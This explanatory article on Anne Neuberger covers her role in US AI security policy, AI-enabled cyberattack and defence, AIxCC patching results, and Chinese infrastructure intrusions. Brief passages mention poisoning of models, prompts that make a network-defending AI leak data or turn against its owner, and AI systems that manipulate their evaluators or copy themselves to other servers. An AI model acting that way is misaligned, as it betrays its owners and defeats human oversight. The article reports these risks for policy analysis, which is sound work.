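# Anne Neuberger on AI security, AI-enabled cyberattacks and US policy

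## Who is Anne Neuberger, and what part did she play in the Biden administration's AI policy?

Anne Neuberger is a former American national security official who was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. She worked mainly on the security side of the administration's AI policy, which other people led. After leaving the White House, she wrote and lectured on cyber conflict and artificial intelligence. Since June 2026 she has been a general partner and head of global affairs at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

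### Before the White House

Neuberger earned master's degrees in business and in international affairs at Columbia University and directed technology and operations at a large financial services firm. She entered government as a White House fellow, through a programme that places people from outside government in senior offices for a year, and served at the Department of Defense. According to the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford University, she held senior posts at the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) between 2007 and 2021. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

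In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, passed files on the agency's surveillance to journalists. The NSA then made Neuberger its first chief risk officer. According to *Anne Neuberger*, a biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, she built a programme for managing risk across the agency and guided the repair of its relations with companies and foreign partners. She was also civilian deputy director of intelligence operations, a branch of more than 19,000 people, and she founded and led the Cybersecurity Directorate, which had 4,000 people. The directorate opened the NSA's first unclassified centre for sharing threat information with private firms. These accounts come from institutions that have given her posts, so their job titles and headcounts are more reliable than their praise.

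### What the White House post could do

A deputy national security adviser is on the president's staff and works under the national security adviser, who was Jake Sullivan under Biden. The deputy can convene agencies, help draft documents for the president to sign, and give policy advice, but cannot issue binding rules for companies or fine them.

In June 2023, Neuberger said in CyberScoop's *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats* that her job was to "coordinate policy across the US government". Her example was the threat from Chinese hackers to critical infrastructure such as power, water, pipelines and hospitals, most of which is privately owned in the United States. In the past the White House would have called in the Departments of Defense, State and Justice. She also brought in the agencies responsible for the environment, transport, aviation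 and health, because they know how a water system or a pipeline works and where an attacker might strike. Intelligence officers briefed the leaders of the Environmental Protection Agency, perhaps for the first time.

Those civilian agencies also hold most of the legal powers over their sectors. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, operator of the country's largest pipeline for refined fuel, with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment. The government then set minimum security requirements for pipelines, and later for railways and airports. In an exit interview for Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security* (2025), Neuberger said that 100% of pipelines, 70% of railways and 60% of airports complied. Her office could push for such requirements, but only an agency with authority over the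 sector could impose them, and even then parts of the administration's programme ran into legal trouble.

The government had two tools that didn't require a regulator. It could set security conditions on the products federal agencies buy, and Neuberger advised her successors to "use the power of procurement" in this way. It could also invite others to cooperate. She convened the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of governments that work together against ransomware, and in 2023 the White House took a similar approach with the AI companies.

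### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The administration's push on AI began outside Neuberger's office. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) starts its account in March 2023, when Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the new systems could do. Neuberger's first documented step came at the end of April, when she met privately with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms on the sidelines of RSA, a large security conference, and urged them to watermark content, according to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*. A watermark here is a hard-to-remove marker inside a picture, recording or text that shows where it came from. She wanted watermarks as a defence against AI-made disinformation.

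On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list of participants published by the White House (2023) includes Sullivan, Prabhakar, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, but not Neuberger. The companies asked for a further meeting on cyber threats. In the June interview, Neuberger said "we" had given key firms classified briefings, followed by detailed discussions of security practice and insider threats (theft or sabotage by a company's own staff). She also said "a set of voluntary controls" was already under discussion with the companies, and credited the president and vice president with convening the companies.

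The result came on 21 July, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, and these bear most directly on security:

- to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers that include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks;
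- to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for model weights they have not released;
- to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can use, in their AI systems;
- to develop ways, such as watermarking, for users to know when content is AI-made.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND, a US research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, since a thief gets the product of the developer's data, computing and research without paying for any of it. Under the promise, companies could still publish weights, provided they had considered the security risks first.

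Neuberger had been pressing the companies that spring on the subjects of two of these promises. The pledge on weights covers both cybersecurity and insider threats, as her briefings did, and she had asked for watermarking in April. It is reasonable to think that her work contributed to both promises, but the White House did not say who had negotiated which one, and Google had announced its own watermarking plans before the commitments came out. Pre-release testing concerned the whole White House effort, and nothing links it to her in particular.

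The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and there was no public check on whether companies kept them. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Nextgov's *White House official tees up AI executive order* (2023) reports that Neuberger, speaking at the US Chamber of Commerce that month, called the commitments important but said they would have to keep evolving "to really make them real".

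### Executive Order 14110

At the same event, Neuberger previewed the next step, an executive order, which is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. Such an order can use only the powers that existing law provides, and a later president can amend or revoke it. Neuberger called the coming order "incredibly comprehensive" and "a bridge to regulation", and said it would push at the limits of the law while staying within them. Any regulation beyond those limits would need new legislation from Congress.

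Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It runs to about 35 pages and covers workers, civil rights, privacy and immigration as well as security. Its most demanding requirements for AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make demands on industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave.

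Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with that minimum capacity would take just under twelve days to reach the threshold for a general model. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. For models whose weights anyone may download, the order called only for a public consultation and a report on their risks and benefits.

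A second group of duties covered infrastructure and cyber defence, which is closer to Neuberger's own field. Agencies had 90 days to assess how AI could make critical infrastructure more vulnerable, and had to repeat the assessment every year. The Department of Homeland Security had to add AI risk guidance to the safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. The national security adviser and the budget director then had to coordinate steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory, which fits her phrase about a bridge to regulation quite literally. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems.

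President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). In 2026 the Trump administration issued an order on AI and cybersecurity, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* calls "light-touch". The administration also introduced a classified cybersecurity review of frontier models, the most capable of their time, which reportedly excludes open models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

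### How much of the order was hers

The order made the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, chair of a new White House AI Council. Reed oversaw national AI policy, according to his Tech Policy Press biography, *Bruce Reed*. Biden spent 70 minutes with his aides on the final text, in a meeting scheduled for 30, according to Fortune (2023). Aides told Landers and Barr that former President Barack Obama also helped with the drafting (*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023).

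The order's security provisions do not mention Neuberger's post, and it is not among the members of the council. Several security tasks went to Sullivan, her superior: the move towards mandatory guidelines, the reports on the pilot projects and, jointly with the deputy chief of staff, a national security memorandum on AI. Much of that work would naturally have come to her, though this cannot be confirmed from the text alone.

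Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (2024) provides the most direct outside evidence, giving her "a key role" in the White House response to AI and describing her as "involved in crafting" EO 14110. She told Axios in January 2025 that AI had been one of the main themes of her office's work, alongside China and software makers' liability for flaws in their products. Her later biographies claim less. CISAC credits her with "components of AI policy". The Hoover Institution lists the orders and memoranda of which she was a principal architect, including the January 2025 cybersecurity order (EO 14144), but leaves out EO 14110. Her a16z biography mentions quantum technology and telecommunications but not AI policy. These omissions are weaker evidence than they might be, because by 2025 there was little to gain from claiming credit for a revoked order.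 Still, they fit the rest of the record, in which she contributed in a clear area of expertise but was not the order's chief author.

### Her posts since 2025

Neuberger left the White House on 17 January 2025. Stanford named her Payne Distinguished Lecturer that year, and Hoover made her a distinguished visiting fellow for the 2025–26 academic year, with a project on deterrence in an era of AI. In July 2025 RUSI, a British defence and security institute, appointed her a distinguished fellow for an initial three years. RUSI also listed her as a strategic adviser to Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory.

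Her commercial ties began in August 2025, when she joined a16z as a part-time adviser, as Axios' *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2025) reported that month. By early 2026 she was also a strategic adviser to Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, and she spoke under that title at the company's AI summit (Webex's *Geo-Politics & AI*). In June 2026 she went full time at a16z, where she builds relations with foreign governments, at first mainly for the firm's more mature companies. She has therefore had a stake in the industry while publishing on AI, cyber defence or regulation since August 2025.

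### Her reservation about the order

Neuberger joined a16z even though its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had backed Trump in 2024. She had worked on EO 14110, which seems to have been their breaking point with Biden, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*. In the same article, she acknowledged the rift and implied that she had not fully supported the order, because it focused on AI's risks and in effect shut out the benefits. The article paraphrases this reservation, so its exact strength is uncertain. Horowitz played down her part in the order and said the firm had regularly worked with her on national security.

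It is hard to reconcile with what she said in office. In April 2024 she told an audience at Harvard Law School that Biden had wanted his officials to grapple with "the promise and the peril". She contrasted this with the European Union, which she described as "very focused on the risks, less on the promotion", according to Nakoulima, Olmos and Yoon in *Biden National Security Official Discusses AI and Cybersecurity at Harvard Law School*. Three days before Trump revoked the order, she still cited it to Axios as an example of the administration's work to use AI for cyber defence, which is a benefit of the technology. The order also has a section on innovation, which includes easier visas for AI specialists.

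Neuberger may still have had this reservation before 2026. Officials defend their president's policy in public whatever they argued in private, and the order's reporting duties, which companies felt most directly, do concern only risk. In 2023 she said she was "not generally a doomer" and talked readily about drug discovery and emergency call centres, while also saying that AI brought "very new and major risks". Someone with those views could well have wanted a different balance. But there is no record of her saying so while in office, and by June 2026 she and Horowitz both had reason to play down her part in the order.

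## How does she think AI changes cyberattack and cyber defence?

Neuberger sorts the security risks of AI into two kinds. The first is the use of AI in cyberattacks, which she said it makes faster and deeper in The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/ Miriam Vogel & Anne Neuberger* (2026), published a month before she went full time at a16z. The second is flaws in the models themselves. An attacker may tamper with a model, or poison it by adding corrupted examples to its training data. If a bank then uses that model to decide on loans, or a utility uses it to run part of an electricity grid, the flaw becomes part of their systems.

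Neuberger has not ruled out the separate risk of losing control over AI, in which a capable system pursues aims its makers never intended and resists correction. When CyberScoop asked her in 2023 whether AI might threaten the human species, she said the technology "has elements that we don't understand" and spoke of the need to work out which risks were most significant. Her main worries at the time were malware, deepfakes, tailored phishing and biological weapons, all of which involve a person with bad intentions. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recommends that reviews before release also look for models that manipulate their evaluators or copy themselves to other servers.

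Both of her kinds of risk can arise in the same system, because the AI a company buys to cope with faster attacks can itself be attacked. CSIS describes attackers using cleverly worded prompts to make an AI system that guards a network reveal confidential information or turn its defences against its owner.

### The steps of an attack

At the Munich Security Conference in early 2025, Neuberger divided a cyberattack into four steps: finding vulnerabilities in code, identifying a target, finding where it is exposed, and carrying out the attack. AI "definitely accelerates any number of those steps", she said in The Record's *Anne Neuberger on AI*. Her one concrete example was that adversaries were already using AI to tailor spearphishing emails, which are written to trick a particular person into giving up a password or opening a malicious file.

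In office she had put more weight on the search for flaws. She told a conference in September 2024 that China and Russia were looking for "zero days" in American energy systems, meaning flaws the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, according to Federal News Network's *Biden admin pushing ‘promise’ of AI for cyber defense*. At the same event Matt Hartman, an official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said attackers' use of AI was only at the "starting gate", with more believable phishing and automated scanning. He was more worried about attackers automating later steps, such as keeping a foothold in a network and gaining wider privileges inside it.

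AI models have since begun to manage those later steps in tests. Lyptus Research measures how long a human would need for the hacking tasks a model can complete. That figure grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to roughly three hours in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, and one model reached 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process more text. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert some 20 hours. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading American model up to step 11 of that attack and then stalled, at an estimated $46 a run, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July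 2026. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-guarded network would be harder to attack. Still, Neuberger's list from early 2025 has held up, and the evidence has grown most for the attack itself, the step she illustrated least.

### Why she expects defenders to gain more

Neuberger, who has led both offensive and defensive teams, notes that defenders were at a disadvantage long before AI, because an attacker has to find only one way into a building while the defender must check every door, window and ceiling. AI helps attackers by letting them "jiggle every doorknob continuously and at scale", she said in May 2026, but defenders can use it to do the same to their own building first.

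The reasoning is that checking for weaknesses has always been limited by skilled labour, and a shortage of labour hurts the side with more to check. An attacker who needed only one weakness could often find it by hand, while a hospital with three overworked security staff could never check all of its systems. Automated checking gives the hospital coverage it never had. In 2024 Neuberger named three uses of AI for defence: searching activity logs for signs of intrusion, writing more secure code, and patching existing flaws. The following June she added measurement. Neuberger, who had coordinated the work under Biden, acknowledged that there "wasn't a way to really measure" at the time how well critical infrastructure would stand up to a hostile state (Livesay, 2025, *Former NSC cyber official Neuberger sees opportunity for AI-driven ‘reboot’*).

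The argument that AI helps defence more holds only if defenders search for flaws before attackers do and fix what they find. Neuberger stated the first condition herself in Munich, where she said AI could make the bigger difference for defence "if we move out quickly". Neither condition is guaranteed, and attackers can easily run the same search on thousands of organisations at once and target whichever is slowest to find and fix its flaws.

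Outside experts largely share her view of the long run but are more pessimistic about the next few years. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises an expert consultation by the US National Academies, which found that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because it cuts the time, skill and effort an attack takes. Defenders may gain the advantage later, with enough investment. CSIS expects "severe vulnerability" until AI-enabled defences are in place everywhere. Neuberger herself calls this period a "painful path", so they differ mostly in emphasis, though hospitals, for example, could suffer considerable harm in the meantime.

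### Writing the patch

Neuberger said in 2024 that finding a flaw "helps offense and defense", so she also wanted AI to produce patches much faster. In May 2026 she said models could do this but needed to get better at it. The best public test of this ability is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a prize competition that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2023.

Teams built fully automated systems to secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The systems scored points for finding flaws, proving that the flaws were real and patching them correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy. The rules forbade human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The organisers planted flaws in real software so that they could score the systems against a known total. DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that the prizes totalled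 $29.5 million and that finalists had to agree to release their systems to the public. A federal health research agency, ARPA-H, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million towards prizes and moving the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

In the August 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing AI systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Neuberger called these early results promising enough to justify a pilot project in the energy sector. In the final a year later, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

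These results combine the work of seven teams, so no single system can have done better and most systems probably did worse. The systems left twenty planted flaws unfixed. They all missed nine of these, and an attacker with similar tools might well have missed them too. The other eleven are more troubling for Neuberger's argument, because the systems found them but failed to fix them, and an attacker with the same tools would have had eleven flaws to exploit.

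The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. All 11 were in Java, according to the slides for DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems patched none of the six flaws in C, an older language that programmers still use for much of the software closest to the hardware. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to apply the 68% figure to old industrial equipment.

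DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The slides show that $152 is the cost per success, which could be either a patch or a proof that a flaw existed. It covers the $359,000 spent on computing and language models, but not the two years of work by the engineers who built the systems. The running cost is still very low, which matters for a defender who has to check everything.

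### Getting the patch installed

In AIxCC, a system's task ended when it submitted a working patch. Hospitals and factories still have to install such patches, and Neuberger has said less about how AI would solve that problem. In June 2025 she told an audience that she did "not have confidence" that any part of US infrastructure could withstand a cyberattack, according to Nextgov's *‘I do not have confidence’ that US infrastructure is cyber-secure*. She blamed old technology, equipment not designed to connect to the internet, and weaker protection for the systems that run machinery than for office computers.

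Patching a manufacturing plant's systems can have side effects, and a plant manager may reasonably prefer a theoretical risk of attack to a production line that stops tomorrow. Neuberger proposes simulating the patch first, for example on a digital twin (a virtual replica of the plant), so that operators are willing to install it. This is plausible, but it addresses only the fear of side effects and doesn't help a hospital whose supplier has stopped issuing updates, or one with nobody free to install them.

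Delay in updating software has also become more dangerous. Developers of open-source software often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares it with the old code can see where the flaw was. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI had tested, had turned the fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Every patch that AI helps to write may therefore also show attackers how to target anyone who has not yet installed it. This is probably the most serious difficulty for Neuberger's argument, since finding and patching flaws faster does little for those who are slowest to install updates and could leave them worse off.

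### What the January 2025 order asked for, and what survived

On 16 January 2025, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, the cybersecurity order that the Hoover Institution lists among Neuberger's initiatives. Section 6 turned much of her argument into tasks for government departments (Federal Register, 2025). Trump rewrote the section less than five months later in *Executive Order 14306* (White House, 2025).

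| Task in EO 14144 | Original deadline | After EO 14306 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department pilot on AI for defending energy infrastructure, followed by an assessment | 180 days after the end of AIxCC | Removed |
| Pentagon programme to use advanced AI models for cyber defence | Mid-October 2025 | Removed |
| Priority funding for large, labelled datasets for research on cyber defence | Mid-June 2025 | Removed |
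| Access for academic researchers to existing datasets | Mid-June 2025 | Kept, due 1 November 2025 |
| Priority for four research topics | Mid-June 2025 | Removed |
| Handling of AI vulnerabilities within agencies' existing procedures | Mid-June 2025 | Kept, due 1 November 2025 |

The energy pilot was the provision closest to what Neuberger argues for. It could cover detecting flaws, managing patches automatically and spotting malicious activity, both on office networks and on the systems that control physical equipment. It would have tried AIxCC's methods at power companies, where installing patches is the hard part, and the required assessment would have shown how well they worked there. Trump's order of 6 June 2025 removed the requirement for the pilot two months before the AIxCC final, so the 180-day period never began. The Energy Department could still choose to run such a pilot.

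The four research topics were cooperation between human analysts and AI, the security of AI coding tools and the code they write, the design of secure AI systems, and the response to incidents involving AI systems. Three of the four concern weaknesses in AI or in what it produces. The provision on vulnerability handling also concerns these weaknesses. It required the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to track and report incidents involving flawed or compromised AI and to share the warning signs. That provision survived almost unchanged. In Neuberger's terms, Trump kept the main practical measure against insecure models and dropped the main projects for using AI in defence. His order kept the statement that AI "has the potential to transform cyber defense", but not the statement that the government must speed up AI's development and deployment.

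His administration returned to the subject in June 2026, after events had made it more urgent. Executive Order 14409 prioritises the defence of military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to widen access to AI-enabled security tools, as HSToday's *President Trump Signs Executive Order to Advance AI Innovation and Security* reports.

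### Mythos, Glasswing and the six-month window

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in long-established, essential software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities the same month. Neuberger acknowledged in the May interview that some people in the cybersecurity community suspected the claims were marketing. But in AISI's tests, the two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured since it began testing in 2023.

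Both companies at first limited access to trusted partners. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, gave companies early use of the model so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything comparable. Neuberger called this approach "a smart one", because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects all its users, and the makers can send out the fix in their regular updates. She had spoken to several participants and said they were building the patches. She also praised OpenAI's practice of verifying users' identities before giving them access. She was an adviser to Cisco at the time, and limiting early access in this way favours large suppliers of network equipment like Cisco.

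But she thought it left a gap. Hospitals run specialised software on top of the common infrastructure, and attackers often get in through that software. Neuberger wanted someone to map this software in each critical sector and secure it quickly, including products that no longer receive updates. She also wanted access for the people who maintain open-source software, which often lacks a large company's backing even though large companies and public services depend on it. She saw a role for government in bringing the parties together and pressing AI companies to act on their own warnings.

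The hurry came from China. Chinese "open source" models, by which she meant models with downloadable weights, were following about six months behind, she said, and that was how long defenders had. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and run it where its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Several groups have measured the gap in cyber capability:

- Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones in spring 2026.
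- AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.
- Epoch AI found 6 to 7 months on 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

Her figure was therefore a good one, and it still is. But it is an average over past models, and AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. CSIS gives a wider range for China as a whole, reporting that most assessments hold that it either already has such capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

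Official warnings similar to hers soon followed. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, reported a warning from an international intelligence alliance that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that it was too late to keep these capabilities from malicious actors.

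That goes a little too far. A lag of half a year gives a large software company time to fix its main products, which was the point of Glasswing. It is much less useful to a hospital that takes longer than that to replace or update a system. Neuberger's six months, counted from April, ended in October 2026, the month Epoch AI reported the Firefox attacks. GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos, but anyone could download it.

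## What does she say about China, and what should the US do?

Neuberger set out her view of China most fully in *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, an essay in Foreign Affairs. She argues that China has gained the means to disrupt American infrastructure from the inside, and that the United States can't deter it with threats while its own defences are so poor. She sees AI as a way to repair those defences. The essay came out in August 2025, the month she became an adviser to a16z, but she had already proposed its main remedy in June.

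### Salt Typhoon

Her main example is Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. American officials link it to the Chinese government. The hackers first gained administrator access, which lets a user change how a network runs. They did this by exploiting flaws in the companies' security products, such as firewalls, and using passwords stolen in unrelated hacks. They then installed malware and took over legitimate programs to keep their access. They used the computers, servers and routers they controlled to move into other companies' networks and look for the best places to spy from.

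This let the hackers copy conversations and use the nearest cell tower to locate a phone, so they could have followed intelligence officers and police around the country. The hackers had been inside some companies for years, Neuberger said in a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, a podcast she recorded in 2026 as an adviser to the firm. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace* reports that two years later, the United States still can't say with confidence that they are gone.

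Neuberger chaired the meetings on the government's response. She said law enforcement officials resisted sitting at the same table as the telecoms regulator, although the regulator knew the industry best. Several companies feared that sharing information about the attacks would breach antitrust law. She had Justice Department lawyers tell the companies' chief executives directly that it would not, because telecoms companies don't compete on cybersecurity. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, replied on the podcast that such guidance isn't binding and depends too much on which administration is in office.

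### Hidden access to water, power and transport

Neuberger worries more about pre-positioning than about espionage such as Salt Typhoon. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. Investigators have found Chinese malware in American energy, water, pipeline and transport systems. According to her essay, the intruders consistently gain control of the systems that run the equipment, make sure they can keep that control, and then lie dormant.

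She sees this as preparation for sabotage, because the intruders show little interest in gathering intelligence and have chosen targets that matter to the military. Military bases depend on civilian power, water and communications, and troops deploy through commercial airports. In a crisis over Taiwan, China could delay American forces by disrupting railways and ports without bombing a base. It could also threaten blackouts along the East Coast, so that voters ask why their country is getting involved. China denies responsibility for Salt Typhoon and the malware.

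American intelligence agencies agree with her. An annual threat assessment, quoted in War on the Rocks, found that China would consider such attacks if it thought a major war with the United States was imminent. Their agreement is hardly independent, since Neuberger worked from the same intelligence in office. The article also points out that attacking infrastructure would be a major step for a country whose hackers are best known for spying. There is good evidence that China has the access, but much less evidence about when it would use it.

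Neuberger adds that the access could deter a president even if China never used it. This would work only if the president knew about the access, and defenders could then try to remove it. But she says they can rarely prove they have removed an intruder, who will probably come back anyway.

### Why she thinks China is ahead

The essay attributes China's advantage to its form of government. From the late 1990s Beijing built the Great Firewall to censor the internet, then found that the same technology could spot malicious code headed for a power grid or water plant. Chinese authorities can monitor this infrastructure in real time. In the United States, thousands of private companies own the infrastructure, and the government may not monitor many of their networks without consent, because the Constitution protects private communications from search and seizure. A water plant in a small Ohio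 town has whatever security it can afford, which often means default passwords and outdated software. Because China had less to fear from retaliation, it could invest heavily in attack.

The American half of this comparison is better supported than the Chinese half. The essay gives no example of the Great Firewall stopping a foreign attack on a Chinese plant. The legal limits on monitoring also don't explain every American failure. In *SUN SHIELD*, a Carnegie Mellon report from January 2025, Krejsa emphasises decades of haphazard digitisation that left infrastructure ageing and vulnerable. Neuberger also named old technology as a cause in June 2025. This matters for policy because replacing old equipment costs money but doesn't require anyone to give up privacy.

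Her title also makes a stronger claim than some other assessments do. CSIS calls China a peer competitor, and Dutch military intelligence puts its offensive capabilities "on an even footing" with America's, according to OODA Loop's *Competing with China in Cyberspace*. Her title and these assessments can all be true if she is right about defence, since a country that attacks equally well and defends better is ahead overall.

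### Digital twins and the water plant

Neuberger proposes a national effort to build digital twins of several hundred of the most sensitive US infrastructure systems, with their owners' consent, rather than copying China's surveillance. The Energy Department would start with the power grid, which it has already modelled. It could also draw on classified knowledge of Chinese methods and on AI experts at national laboratories. Rolls-Royce already runs digital twins of its jet engines, and NATO teams have used a twin and test beds to practise attacking and defending Singapore's infrastructure.

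At a water plant, for example, engineers would build a replica from the plant's design, its control software and live readings from its pumps and valves, and the security team would then attack the replica. Suppose they find one flaw that lets an intruder change the dose of chlorine and another that only interrupts billing. The operators can't fix everything, so they fix the chlorine controls first. After the test, the team can keep comparing the plant's behavior with what the replica predicts. If a valve opens or the pressure changes unexpectedly, they can look for an intruder before any physical damage occurs.

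Digital twins of whole regions could show how a failure at one point in the grid would spread. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Biden asked Neuberger how likely Russian cyberattacks on the United States were. She said on the podcast that she had no good answer because, outside the pipeline sector, the government couldn't even see whether companies met a minimum security standard. Officials would be able to answer Biden's question with the twins.

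In the water example, comparing the plant with its twin would reveal the sabotage as it began, but not the malware that had lain dormant for years, because dormant malware doesn't move any valves. An intruder who falsified the sensor readings might also hide the sabotage from this comparison. Testing attacks is probably the more valuable use of a twin, but it needs a very detailed replica. A model of the water flow can show what happens when the wrong valve opens, but finding out whether an intruder could open it requires a copy of the plant's software and network.

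Neuberger acknowledges that owners may regard such details as proprietary and will need time to form the necessary partnerships with government experts. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, warns that connected digital twins are among the technologies that give attackers more ways in. A government collection of twins would also reveal the country's worst weaknesses, so it would be a prime target for Chinese spies. The Ohio plant would probably not get a twin, since a programme for several hundred systems would have to leave out most small towns.

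### Threats, red lines and two ideas for study

Neuberger thinks better defences would also make American threats more believable. A president can't be confident that the country would withstand an exchange of cyberattacks, so a threat to start one isn't convincing. Once defences improve, she wants the United States to be able to strike things Beijing values. She prefers military targets to Chinese power or water systems, because striking them would comply with international law and might have more effect on Chinese strategy.

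The threat has to be specific enough to believe but not so specific that China can fix the weakness it depends on. Neuberger cites Ukraine, which strengthened its power grid's defences in response to Russian cyberattacks on the grid years before the 2022 invasion.

Her red line is harder to defend. In the essay she says that pre-positioning in certain civilian infrastructure should count as crossing it. But by her own account China has already done this, so the United States would have to retaliate at once or show that it didn't mean what it said. In her 2025 Payne Lecture at Stanford, she drew the line at attacks that would cause mass disruption, such as to the power grid or air traffic control, according to Stanford FSI's *Event Recap*. That version is easier to enforce, but it leaves China's hidden access in place.

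The lecture also raised two more aggressive ideas, which Neuberger offered as subjects for research rather than as policy:

- **Regulated hack-backs.** The government would allow companies under attack by criminal groups to strike back at them, under careful rules. The aim is to raise the cost of ransomware for gangs that have a safe haven in Russia.
- **Reciprocal commercial espionage.** The United States has largely refrained from stealing business secrets in return for Chinese theft. A threat to start doing so might make Beijing reconsider.

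Both have risks. Attackers often work through other people's computers, as the Salt Typhoon intruders did, so a company that strikes back may hit another victim. If the US stole trade secrets, it would abandon the principle behind the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced commercial cyber theft. But China soon broke that agreement, so the principle has done little to protect American companies.

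OODA Loop doubts that threats of punishment deter China in cyberspace at all and argues for a strategy beyond deterrence. Neuberger partly agrees. She told the Stanford audience that offensive capabilities alone would not deter, because the effects of a cyberattack are often ambiguous and the attacker is hard to identify. She claims only that resilience, retaliation and clear warnings together could create enough doubt to prevent a first strike.

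She also called for a national alert system that could identify and block attacks on the most critical infrastructure in real time. This fits awkwardly with the rest of her argument, because such a system would presumably need live data from private networks, which the government can't collect without the owners' consent.

### From the essay to the November 2026 plan

There is no sign that a national programme of digital twins has begun. An energy-sector pilot on AI-enabled defence might have been a start, but Trump cancelled the requirement for it two months before the essay appeared. On the 2026 podcast, Neuberger still spoke of what would be possible "if we create a digital twin" of parts of the grid. Later that year, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means* listed "digital replicas" of energy and water systems among her future priorities.

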